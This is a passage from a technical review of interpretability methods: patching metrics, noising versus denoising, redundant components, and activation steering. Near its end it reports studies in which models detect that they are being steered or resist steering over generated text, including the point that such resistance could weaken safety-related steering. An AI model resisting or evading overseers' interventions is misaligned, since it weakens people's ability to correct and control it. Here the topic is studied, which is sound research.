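Zhang and Nanda compared probability, logit difference and KL divergence as patching metrics by restoring clean activations in corrupted runs of models with up to 6 billion parameters. On the IOI task, they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, and restored one attention head of GPT-2 small at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across all heads.

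Probability and logit difference detected the same number of heads in every class except the negative name mover heads, where probability missed one of the two, the eleventh head in layer 11. Restoring this head lowered the probability of "Mary" by 0.022, less than the 0.027 fall needed for detection. The probability had little room to fall because it was only 0.03 in the corrupted run, and the head removed almost three-quarters of that.

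Zhang and Nanda confirmed this explanation by corrupting the prompt more severely. They replaced all three names with unrelated ones, which reduced the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. Probability then detected neither negative head, while logit difference detected both.

When Zhang and Nanda replaced the first "John" and the first "Mary" with random names, they detected all three name mover heads and both negative heads with logit difference. With KL divergence they detected the three name mover heads but neither negative head, and with probability only one name mover head. A missed head may still have a sizable effect here, because strong effects elsewhere raise the standard deviation and therefore the detection cutoff.

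Whether the probability metric can miss negative heads depends on the direction of patching. In Zhang and Nanda's clean IOI runs, the correct name had an average probability of about 48%, so removing a negative head can raise it substantially. On an easy factual prompt, where the model already gives the right answer a probability of 99%, removing a negative head could raise it by at most one percentage point, so the metric could miss the head.

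The metric also affected where models seemed to process facts. Meng and colleagues (2022), who developed ROME, had proposed that models recall facts in middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, such as the last token of "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, five adjacent layers at a time, and compared the total effect at the last subject token with that at the middle subject tokens.

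| How they corrupted the prompt | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject with a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding Gaussian noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token matters much more than the middle tokens when measured by probability. The difference is smaller when measured by logit difference with word replacement, and with noise the last token matters less than the middle ones on that metric.

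Part of the gap probably arises because probability is a nonlinear function of the logit difference. For example, a model with only two possible answers might have a logit difference of −7 in the corrupted run and 7 in the clean run. A patch that moves the logit difference a quarter of the way to its clean value raises the probability of the original answer from 0.001 to 0.03, while a patch that moves it halfway raises the probability to 0.5. The second patch has twice the effect in logits but more than 17 times the effect in probability, so moderate effects are almost invisible in a plot of probabilities.

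The choice of metric can reverse the sign of a result. In a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt with noise and restored each head. The second head in layer 6 helped the model according to probability and KL divergence but hurt it according to logit difference. When they corrupted the prompt by replacing words instead, the head did not stand out on any of the metrics.

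Ratios of probabilities are even more fragile. In a study of arithmetic in GPT-J, Stolfo and colleagues (2023) used a metric that divides the change in the correct answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the sharp peak this metric shows and traced it to the denominator, which is tiny under word replacement. A rise of 0.01 in probability scores 10 if the corrupted-run probability is 0.001, but only 0.1 if it is 0.1.

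Two more recent comparisons found little difference between metrics. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL divergence with a metric based on the model's internal vectors. On one task in Llama-3.1-8B, the two metrics' heat maps of the important heads and neurons looked nearly identical. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that KL divergence led to the same qualitative conclusions as logit or probability differences. Its main results omit KL divergence because rounding in Pythia-160M turned some very small probabilities into zeros, which made the divergence infinite.

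These results are compatible with Zhang and Nanda's. Metrics should agree on a component that strongly favours the right answer and has little other effect, and such components dominate many rankings. The metrics disagree on components that work against the right answer, boost both candidate answers or have moderate effects. Calculating several metrics takes almost no extra compute once the model has run, so there is little reason to report only one.

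### Noising and denoising

Heimersheim and Nanda use *noising* to mean copying corrupted activations into a clean run, which tests necessity, and *denoising* to mean copying clean activations into a corrupted run, which tests sufficiency. They warn that the two are not symmetric, and illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", using random words as the corrupted prompts. An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize".

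Noising any part of this circuit, including the head, the neuron and the embeddings of the two words, breaks the behaviour. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head brings back "Nobel", but the neuron still receives the wrong word in place of "Peace". Restoring the neuron alone works because its clean activation already contains the result of every earlier step. Successful denoising therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit, a point or set of points through which all the needed information passes, but reveals little about what comes before it.

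The direction of patching matters when researchers test a whole circuit. Miller and colleagues distinguish between restoring the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run and corrupting everything outside the circuit in a clean run. Both methods test whether the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. But the first lets clean information travel from the restored components through connections outside the circuit, while the second, when done with edge ablation, confines it to the circuit.

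*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a patch that changes the output does not show that the patched component is *the* mechanism, because other components may be equally able to change it. The paper recommends testing in both directions as a practical step. Even then, the patched component can be called sufficient only in combination with everything the corrupted run still does normally, such as processing the grammar of the sentence.

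### AND and OR arrangements

The two directions differ most when the components' effects do not simply add. In an AND arrangement, the output needs both A and B, while in an OR arrangement either one is enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third arrangement, the *ADDER*, in which each component makes its own contribution.

The table also includes a head (A) with a dormant backup (B) that restores 70% of A's contribution when A is missing. Suppose A and B together supply 3 logits in the clean run and none in the corrupted run.

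| Arrangement | Noise A | Noise B | Noise both | Denoise A | Denoise B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| OR, both active | 0 | 0 | −3 | +3 | +3 |
| ADDER, 1.5 each | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Head A with dormant backup B | −0.9 | 0 | −3 | +3 | 0 |

Noising one component at a time finds both members of the AND pair and neither member of the OR pair, and denoising does the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. The comparison fits the main head, which looks unimportant under noising (−0.9) and fully important under denoising (+3), but it doesn't fit the backup. Denoising copies in the backup's activation from the clean run, where the backup was doing nothing, so neither direction detects it. Only removing both heads shows that the backup matters. This lowers the metric by 3, while the drops from removing each head separately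 add up to 0.9.

Chen and colleagues use the difference between the two directions to classify connections. They build one circuit by noising and another by denoising. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDERs. They tested this in GPT-2 small on the IOI task by removing one or two connections into the same component and measuring the KL divergence. The results fit the labels:

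- For AND gates, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two.
- For OR gates, removing one did very little.
- For ADDERs, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

When Chen and colleagues matched the labels to the known IOI circuit, OR gates almost always received connections from heads with the same function, and AND gates from heads with different functions. We would expect this if OR gates reflect redundancy and AND gates reflect successive steps of the algorithm.

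The classification depends on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it includes weak ADDER connections that the denoising circuit leaves out, and these look like AND gates. Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by giving both circuits the same number of connections. The share of each gate type also varied with the search algorithm, so it does not measure how much redundancy GPT-2 contains.

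Combining the two directions gave more complete circuits. Removing the combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, and the combined circuits varied less between random seeds. The combined and noising circuits were about equally faithful. An OR gate needs only one working input, so a circuit that omits the other can be just as faithful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones.

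*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) ran a larger experiment, patching whole layers on 71 pairs of prompts. The attention layer at depth 24 ranked first in both directions, with a noising effect of about 0.56. For both this layer and the attention layer at depth 21, denoising had a much smaller effect than noising. The paper concludes that these layers are more necessary than sufficient. This is the AND pattern, which suggests that the layers depend on others that stay corrupted during denoising.

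Noising and denoising also differ from deleting a component. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyses an idealised model in which component $i$ has activation $\alpha_i$ and affects a decision with weight $\beta_i$. Patching it from prompt A into prompt B changes the decision score by $\beta_i(\alpha_i(A)-\alpha_i(B))$, while deleting it changes the score in proportion to $\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B)$. If the activation is 3 on A and 0.1 on B and the weight is 1, patching moves the score by 2.9 and deletion by 0.1. Neither effect bounds the other, so a patch can flip the model's answer even when deleting any single component leaves it unchanged.

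### Changing one choice at a time

The metric, the direction and the replacement value interact, so a ranking that holds for one combination may fail for another. Take the clean run with logits of 5, 2 and 3 again, and suppose three heads contribute to it:

- The *booster* adds 2 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John" on every prompt.
- The *selector* adds 1 to the correct name.
- The *copier* adds 3 to the correct name and has a backup that restores 70% of this.

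The corrupted prompt is a sentence with three different names. On this prompt, the selector, the copier and the backup add nothing to either "Mary" or "John". The table shows the size of each head's effect, with the largest in bold.

| Direction | Replacement | Metric | Booster | Selector | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Zero | Logit difference | 0 | **1** | 0.9 |
| Noising | Zero | Probability | **0.36** | 0.18 | 0.16 |
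| Noising | Resample | Probability | 0 | **0.18** | 0.16 |
| Noising | Resample | Logit difference | 0 | **1** | 0.9 |
| Denoising | Resample | Logit difference | 0 | 1 | **3** |

Each row differs from the one above it in a single choice. Switching from logit difference to probability moves the booster from last place to first. Switching from zero ablation to resampling moves the booster back to last, because its output is the same on both prompts. The next change of metric does not affect the order. Reversing the direction of patching then puts the copier first, because its backup masks most of its contribution under noising but none under denoising.

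The booster matters only when the experiment uses zero ablation and measures probability. A researcher who varied the metric only under resampling would conclude that the metric is irrelevant, while one who varied it only under zero ablation would conclude that it matters. Varying one choice at a time from a default setting can therefore miss an interaction.

The way scores are averaged over prompts also affects the result. Wang and colleagues divided the IOI circuit's average logit difference by the model's average. Miller and colleagues calculated the percentage for each prompt and then averaged, which gave much higher scores. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit has 3 and 2. The first method gives 5/5, or 100%, while the second averages 75% and 200% to give 137.5%. Prompts where the full model's logit difference is close to zero have the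 most influence on the second score. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher specifies the ablation method and the metric.

### What "important" means when either component would do

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the trouble with OR arrangements to the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973. On this theory, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without the cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock or without Billy's, so its breaking depends on neither. This is called *overdetermination*. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, it is called *preemption*.

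Mueller points out that backup heads are cases of preemption. He writes that ablation will find the active component but not the backup, which appears only once the active component is gone. But ablation finds the active component only because compensation in language models is usually incomplete. If the backup compensated fully, ablation would miss the main head too, just as Suzy's rock looks irrelevant when Billy's would have broken the bottle anyway.

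In cases of preemption, a researcher can still measure the active component's direct effect by holding the backup at its normal output. Removing the head that gives 3 logits causes a direct loss of 3 logits but a total loss of 0.9, so a paper that calls the head "important" or "unimportant" has to state whether it means the direct or the total effect.

This method fails for overdetermination. When both components are active, holding B at its normal value and removing A changes nothing, because B's normal value is enough on its own. Only removing both reveals their joint contribution of 3, and no experiment determines how to divide it between them. One convention, the Shapley value from game theory, averages each component's effect over the possible orders of removal. Each component of the OR pair then gets 1.5. The same rule gives the head 1.95 and its dormant backup 1.05, so the backup gets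 credit for a normal run in which it did nothing.

It is unclear how often real models contain overdetermined behaviour. Mueller (2024) says that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that components with similar effects usually add up, so that each has a measurable effect of its own. But researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds a cutoff, so components that share an effect can each fall below it and appear to have none. Mueller also disagrees that missing some components is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable, because if models encode certain kinds of information more redundantly than others, the search will keep missing the same kinds.

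He recommends including a component if ablating it harms the behaviour *or* if injecting a high activation into it produces the behaviour. The second test could find the dormant backup that denoising misses, provided the researcher injects the backup's activation from a run with the head removed, not its clean activation. This test also raises the question from earlier sections, since there may be no text that produces a strong backup signal while the head is intact.

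Importance isn't transitive either. In Mueller's example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling toward him, ducks and survives. His survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but his survival doesn't depend on the boulder. The same is true of the earlier two-component network, where B cancels whatever A writes. Removing A changes B, and removing B changes the output, but removing A doesn't change the output.

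Mueller reports sufficient conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2016) for dependence to carry through from A to B to the output. The conditions are that A can bring about every value that B can take, and that every path from A to the output passes through B. Mueller thinks single heads and neurons will rarely meet them, because many components influence B at once and many paths bypass B.

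Earlier work on Pythia-70M had found a feature in layer 3 that helps the model continue numbered lists, but the circuit contained nothing feeding into it. Mueller tried to fix this by repeating the search with that feature's activation as the metric instead of the logit difference. The new circuit contained features for particular numbers in the first layer, features for lists of numbers in the next, and features for increasing sequences after that.

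## Is steering affected by the same two problems?

Steering is more likely to produce off-distribution activations than ablation or patching is, because the researcher sets the size of the edit and often needs a large one to change the model's behaviour. There is less evidence that later layers compensate for steering, and most of it is indirect.

### How researchers build and scale a steering vector

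The common recipe that averages over many prompts on each side is called *contrastive activation addition*. If $D_+$ is the set of prompts that show the wanted behaviour, $D_-$ the set that show its opposite, and $h(x)$ the residual stream at one layer, the steering vector is

$$v=\frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x\in D_+}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x\in D_-}h(x).$$

Averaging removes much of what is specific to individual prompts, such as their topics. The researcher then replaces $h$ with $h+\alpha v$ on a new prompt.

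With $\alpha = 1$, this moves the average $D_-$ activation onto the average $D_+$ activation. Suppose positions along $v$, in units of its length, average 0 in $D_-$ and 1 in $D_+$, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both. At $\alpha = 1$, a typical $D_-$ activation moves to 1, an ordinary value for $D_+$. At $\alpha = 10$, it moves to 10, which is 30 standard deviations above the $D_+$ average.

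Strictly speaking, almost any steering vector takes the activation off-distribution. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, for a random steering vector, the steered activation has zero probability of equaling the model's activation on any other prompt. The proof covers models with random initial weights and extends to trained ones. The result also holds for small vectors, so it can't distinguish harmless steering from destructive steering. A small push may hardly change the output, because the residual stream has stable regions.

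How disruptive a steering vector is depends on its direction as well as its length. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures how strongly a model's behaviour responds to small changes of the steering vector in each direction, and finds some directions catastrophically sensitive. A vector computed as an average difference can also be wrong for a particular prompt. The paper cites a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that steering shifts behaviour opposite to the intended direction on 30 to 50% of inputs. In the paper's own experiments, the vector had the wrong sign at most layers on three of four tasks.

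### Does steering recreate the model's own state?

A vector that makes a model do a task may put the model into its normal state for that task, or it may only push the output toward the right answers. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested the first possibility with *Function Vectors*, a form of steering that averages the outputs of selected attention heads.

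Each prompt contains ten worked examples of a task and then a question. For English-to-Spanish translation, the correct prompt pairs "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato". A shuffled prompt contains the same words but pairs them wrongly, so it no longer demonstrates the task. Shih and colleagues averaged each head's output over correct prompts, inserted that average when the model ran on shuffled prompts, and selected the heads that most improved the answer. The Function Vector is the combined average output of those heads at the last token.

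If steering recreates the model's natural state, then copying the activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled prompt at the steered layer should also restore performance on the task, and the vector should still work after the researcher shrinks it to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts' activations.

They tested these predictions on 64 new prompts in each of two settings:

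- **Qwen2.5-7B**, changing verbs from present to past tense, with the vector added after layer 7 at a coefficient of 15.
- **Llama-3.1-8B**, translating from English to Spanish, with the vector added after layer 8 at a coefficient of 10.

For each intervention, they measured how much it raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to an alternative answer. They divided the average gain by the average gain from a reference intervention, which copies the last token's activation from the correct prompt at the steered layer and every later layer. The reference gained 4.41 nats in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama (one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7) and produced the right answer on every prompt.

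| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activations at all remaining layers (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| Function Vector at full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Correct-prompt activation at the steered layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function Vector at the size of the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural difference, enlarged to the vector's size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
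| Average natural difference from other prompts, enlarged | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function Vector for another task, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Both predictions failed. In Qwen, copying the correct activation at one layer gained about 0.06 nats, while steering gained 2.4. The full-size vectors had lengths of 210.80 in Qwen and 20.22 in Llama, 77 and 26 times the median natural differences they were supposed to reproduce (2.74 and 0.78). Scaled down to that size, the vectors were almost useless.

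In Llama, the translation vector helped and the comparison directions did not, so the vector's direction matters as well as its length. In Qwen, however, the vector for another task worked at least as well as the past-tense vector. A researcher who tested only the past-tense vector could easily have concluded that it represented past tense.

The ratios of 77 and 26 need careful interpretation. The two prompts contain the same words, so the natural difference between them is small by design, and two unrelated prompts would probably differ by much more. Shih and colleagues call the steered activation unnatural only relative to this matched difference, and didn't measure how far it lies from natural activations in general. They also chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there.

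The one-layer copy may have failed because there was little to copy at layer 7 or 8. The heads that supplied the vectors are well after the steered layers, in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, and in the normal run the task information may not reach the last token until those heads have run. Steering would then add the signal at an earlier layer than the model normally does. The experiment is good evidence that steering doesn't recreate the natural state at the steered layer, but the steered model could still reach something like its natural state in later layers.

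### An edit that does change the state

The same paper describes an edit that does seem to change the information the model uses in its computation. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They flipped the model's internal representation of this bit at one token by editing a 16-dimensional subspace, and left the written token unchanged.

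If the model computes from the edited value, the next bit it writes should be the result of applying the next move to that value. This happened on 80% of test items in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. Changing the next move changed the model's answer to match, so the edit had not simply inserted a fixed answer. The effect depended on training the model to write out every state. Models trained only on final answers, or not trained on the task, stayed at chance.

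A Function Vector for the first version also often produced the target bit (on 64.3% of held-out examples), but its edit was 2.19 times as large as the matching edit to the 16-dimensional subspace. Only 5.7 to 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in that subspace. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that later layers might convert the vector into the same representation.

They also gave the two translation and tense models arbitrary output labels and swapped which label was correct. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93.3% of pairs and Llama on 70.3%. Swapping the labels didn't reverse the vector's effect, and part of the effect stayed attached to the same literal label. The vector is therefore not a general signal for "give the correct answer".

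### Why stronger steering makes text worse

Strong steering often makes a model incoherent. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to steering pushing activations away from those that occur naturally. They separate the model's *preference* for a concept from its *utility*, meaning its ability to answer the prompt coherently. If the prompt asks for a restaurant review and the concept is positivity, "The food was excellent" has high preference and high utility, while "food food wonderful ???" has low utility.

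For each prompt they take a matched pair of answers, $A_p$ with the concept and $A_n$ with its opposite, and define

$$\text{preference}=\ln\frac{P(A_p)}{P(A_n)},\qquad \text{utility}=\ln\frac{P(A_p)+P(A_n)}{1-P(A_p)-P(A_n)} .$$

The account rests on two main assumptions. The first is that activations on inputs the model handles well almost always lie on or near a low-dimensional set, the *activation manifold*. The second is that the later layers process an activation less reliably the farther it lies from this set. Xu and colleagues call the average reliability *validity*, a number $D(\alpha)$ between 0 and 1, and assume that it falls as the push gets larger and accounts for most of the loss of ability. They give it the form

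$$D(\alpha)=\Big(1+\frac{(\alpha-\alpha_0)^2}{L}\Big)^{-p},$$

with separate values of $\alpha_0$, $L$ and $p$ for positive and negative coefficients. Here $\alpha_0$ is the point where the steering line meets the manifold, $L$ sets how far the push can go before validity drops, and $p$ sets how quickly it then drops. Steering moves the activation along the preference direction but hardly along the direction for utility, so the two quantities follow different curves:

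$$\text{preference}=(k\alpha+\beta)\,D(\alpha)+b,\qquad \text{utility}=\beta'D(\alpha)+b' .$$

Take $L=4$, $p=1$, $k=1$ and $\beta'=5$, and set the other constants to zero.

| $\alpha$ | Validity | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

Under Xu and colleagues' formulas, preference rises almost in proportion to a small push, peaks and then falls, while utility falls throughout. In experiments with Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, preference rose roughly linearly at first and then levelled off, and utility peaked near $\alpha = 0$. Xu and colleagues fitted the formulas to results from three datasets. For mean-difference vectors, the average $R^2$ for preference was 0.98 in Gemma and 0.97 in Qwen, and for utility it was 0.98 in both.

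These fits describe the curves well but are weak evidence for the explanation. The preference formula has six adjustable constants for each sign of $\alpha$, enough to fit many smooth curves. The fits use only the probabilities of answers, not any measured distance from natural activations, so another cause of declining ability could produce the same curves. The formula also allows validity to peak at a nonzero $\alpha$, although validity is assumed to fall as the push grows. Utility depends only on the two prepared answers, so a fluent third answer lowers it just as gibberish does.

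Xu and colleagues also used their analysis to design SPLIT, a training objective for steering vectors that widens the gap between the two answers while keeping both probable. Its vectors scored higher than those of earlier methods on the AxBench benchmark, which rates outputs on concept, instruction-following and fluency. This supports separating preference from utility, but the objective has no term for distance from the manifold, so the results don't test that part of the account.

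### Steering along the natural activations

If steering does damage by moving activations off their natural distribution, steering along a path that stays within it should do less damage. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B on questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages.

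They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer, such as Wednesday, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve for the days of the week is a closed loop. They then replaced the model's activation with points along either a straight line or the curve from one average to another.

In a simplified picture, the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is then 0.22 from the centre, where there are no natural activations, while the curved path goes through Tuesday and Wednesday. In the experiments, steering along the curve moved the model's answers smoothly through the days in between. Steering along the straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't adjacent, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation, and sometimes shift to unrelated words.

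To measure this, they fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities in normal runs, then summed the distance between the steered outputs and that curve over the whole path. A lower total means more natural outputs.

| Task | Straight path | Path along the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved path was 2.8 times closer on average. They also searched for the activations that would make the outputs follow the natural output curve. The resulting paths resembled the curve through the activations more closely than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for days and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

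Every path in these experiments starts and ends at an average of natural activations, so they don't involve the very long vectors of Shih and colleagues. The experiments show that moderate steering can also produce unnatural outputs if the concept lies on a curve. But layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, where activations largely determine the output, so the close match between the two curves is less surprising than it would be in the middle layers. The method also needs labelled examples and a known ordering, which days and ages have but a concept such as honesty doesn't.

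Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, do without the labels and the ordering by training a network to learn which activations lead to similar outputs. On the same four tasks, their paths reliably reached the intended answer. Compared with the baseline methods, the outputs along the way were 12 times more natural for days and 2.4 times more natural for months, but less natural for letters and ages, which have more possible answers. Their data are a few hundred facts per task with about 21 paraphrases each, and they claim only that a useful approximation to a smooth activation manifold can be learned, not that such a manifold exists.

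A more general approach is to steer in the usual way and then correct the result. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on a language model's activations. Diffusion models learn to turn noise into realistic examples, and those trained on images can make an unrealistic image more natural while preserving what it depicts. The paper uses its diffusion model to correct steered activations in the same way, because ordinary steering can corrupt activations and make the text less fluent.

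This kind of correction can improve the text, but the improvement doesn't show that the language model normally uses the steering direction. The diffusion model learns which activations are common, so a corrected activation may still not be one the language model would reach on that prompt. As with patching, an activation can look natural and still produce the answer through a hidden pathway.

### Do later layers damp a steering vector?

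Some of the mechanisms behind self-repair should also oppose steering. The neuron in the anti-erasure example subtracts 0.7 of whatever an earlier component adds to a logit, so if a researcher adds 10 along the same direction, the neuron subtracts another 7 and the logit rises by only 3. The researcher may then steer harder. If the neuron can't subtract more than 7, adding 20 raises the logit by 13, which is more than four times the effect for twice the steering. Compensation can thus lead researchers to steer at scales where the model no longer responds as it does to natural signals.

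Self-repair plausibly affects steering too. Ahmad and colleagues tested later units and found that most of those that responded in proportion to an edit counteracted it. Their edits kept neurons within their natural range, though, and were not steering vectors.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, tracked a related quantity across layers: the gap between the average steered activation and the average activation on prompts that naturally show the target behaviour. With ordinary steering, this gap shrank over the layers and then levelled off above zero. They attribute the remaining gap to disturbances that ordinary steering can't correct. Adding a term that accumulates the gaps from earlier layers brought it close to zero. They tested a randomly initialised 150-layer model as well as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A random network hasn't learned to compensate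 for anything, so a persistent gap is not by itself evidence of self-repair.

Shih and colleagues added a Function Vector at its usual layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one. If the layers in between had already converted the vector into a lasting task state, the effect would survive the subtraction. In all 14 cases the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted late, from layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama, so the later layers evidently still depend on the vector itself. This is consistent with the residual stream carrying the vector forward, but the test doesn't measure how much of the vector's effect other components cancel.

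*Steering Awareness*, which studies whether models can detect that they have been steered, also follows an added vector through the later layers. For 18 concepts not used in training, the resulting change in the residual stream turned steadily toward a single "detection" direction between layers 28 and 41. Ablating the five most important heads at any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%. The paper considers this consistent with self-repair, but it would also happen if many heads each carried a small part of the signal and none compensated.

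Ali and colleagues (2025) found that contrastive activation addition becomes less effective in larger models, which seem to "drown out" the vector. Larger models could be compensating more strongly, but the vector may also be smaller relative to their natural activations. Comparing the two sizes in each model would help separate these explanations.

The strongest self-repair experiments on ablation hold later heads and neurons at their normal outputs and check how much the effect changes. None of these steering experiments does that. Damping within a forward pass is likely, but its size is unknown.

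### Resistance over many tokens

Steered models also compensate in a different way, in the text they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain something, such as how to calculate probability, while steering them toward an unrelated concept. They did this by adding a direction from a sparse autoencoder to the residual stream at every generated token. They set the strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average, as judged by another language model.

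In one example, the unrelated concept was body positions. Llama-3.3-70B began by describing how to calculate probability while standing and sitting. Then, while the steering was still active, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation. The judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

This kind of recovery was rare. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. In 3.8% of all the steered responses, its last attempt was better than its first, which McKenzie and colleagues call the rate of *endogenous steering resistance*. That rate was below 1% in Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma-2 models. Without steering, no model started again in any of 7,892 responses. The measure counts only explicit restarts, so it misses cases where a model drifts back to the topic without comment. The comparison also doesn't establish whether Llama-3.3-70B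 differs from the other models because of its size, architecture or training.

To find parts of the model involved in this behaviour, they looked for autoencoder features whose activity differed between answers that matched their questions and answers that didn't, and found 26. Setting all 26 to zero during steering lowered the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5% and the resistance rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts were about as good as before. Ablating random features with similar activity didn't reduce the resistance rate, which was 4.2%. The 26 features therefore contribute to the restarts, but about three-quarters still happen without them.

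This resistance differs from self-repair within one forward pass because it takes place over many generated tokens. The model generates off-topic text, which becomes part of its input, then generates a correction and continues from it.

As a control, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. The steered model corrected itself in 2 to 3% of cases in a matched comparison, and about 50% of its corrections succeeded. Reading its own off-topic text is enough to make the model start again, and steering makes a correction less likely.

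Earlier on-topic text doesn't fully explain the model's answers after it corrects itself. In 447 cases where the model had recovered, McKenzie and colleagues compared three conditions under continued steering. Answers with no earlier text scored 8.7 for relevance, continuations of an on-topic opening written without steering scored 30.4, and the model's own text after its correction scored 54.5. The model's specific wording may be a more effective reminder than a general on-topic opening, or internal mechanisms may also help. McKenzie and colleagues can't yet tell which.

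### What the control-tool defence protects

Many researchers steer a model only to change its behaviour. For them, as for users of fact editing, it doesn't matter if the intervention works through a dormant pathway. This defence supports claims about the intervention's results, but not claims about how the model normally works.

| Claim | Does successful control support it? |
|---|---|
| Adding $\alpha v$ produces the behaviour on prompts like those tested | Yes |
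| The steered model keeps its other abilities | Only if the researcher also measures them |
| The vector will work the same way in other contexts | Only for the contexts tested |
| The model represents the concept along $v$ | Weakly, and less so if other directions work as well |
| The model uses $v$ when it shows the behaviour without steering | No |
| The steered output shows what the model would do in the corresponding natural state | No |

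Off-distribution activations also matter to the first three claims, which are practical. If the validity-decay account is right, a vector that works at one strength would damage the model at a higher one. A dormant change of behaviour might appear only in contexts that nobody tested. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that resistance might protect a model against malicious steering but also interfere with steering that prevents harmful output. They tested only harmless, unrelated concepts, so it isn't known whether models resist safety-related steering in the same way.

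The last three claims need evidence that the model uses the same direction at natural sizes. A user who wants Spanish from Llama can reasonably use a vector 26 times as long as the natural difference, but anyone who says that Llama normally translates by moving along that vector has to explain why the vector produced less than 2% of the reference gain at its natural size.

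## How much does agreement between ablation, patching and steering prove?

Since each method has known weaknesses, researchers often use several and trust the results on which the methods agree. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, describes the common practice of combining patching and ablation with probes, which test whether information can be read from an activation. For example, in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), causal tracing (restoring clean activations in a run on a noised prompt), ablation of MLP layers and a gradient-based score all identified the same tokens and layers. The paper concludes that its result is not specific to causal tracing.

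Ablation, patching and steering can agree and still share an error. *XALIGN* (2026), a tool for comparing explanations of a model's predictions, treats agreement between methods as stronger evidence that an explanation is not an artefact of one technique, but not as proof that the explanation is correct.

### What independence contributes

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the claim is that a certain head matters for a task, with a probability of 0.2 before any experiment. Each method gives a positive result 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds by 4. Three positive results raise them from 1:4 to 16:1, a probability of 0.94:

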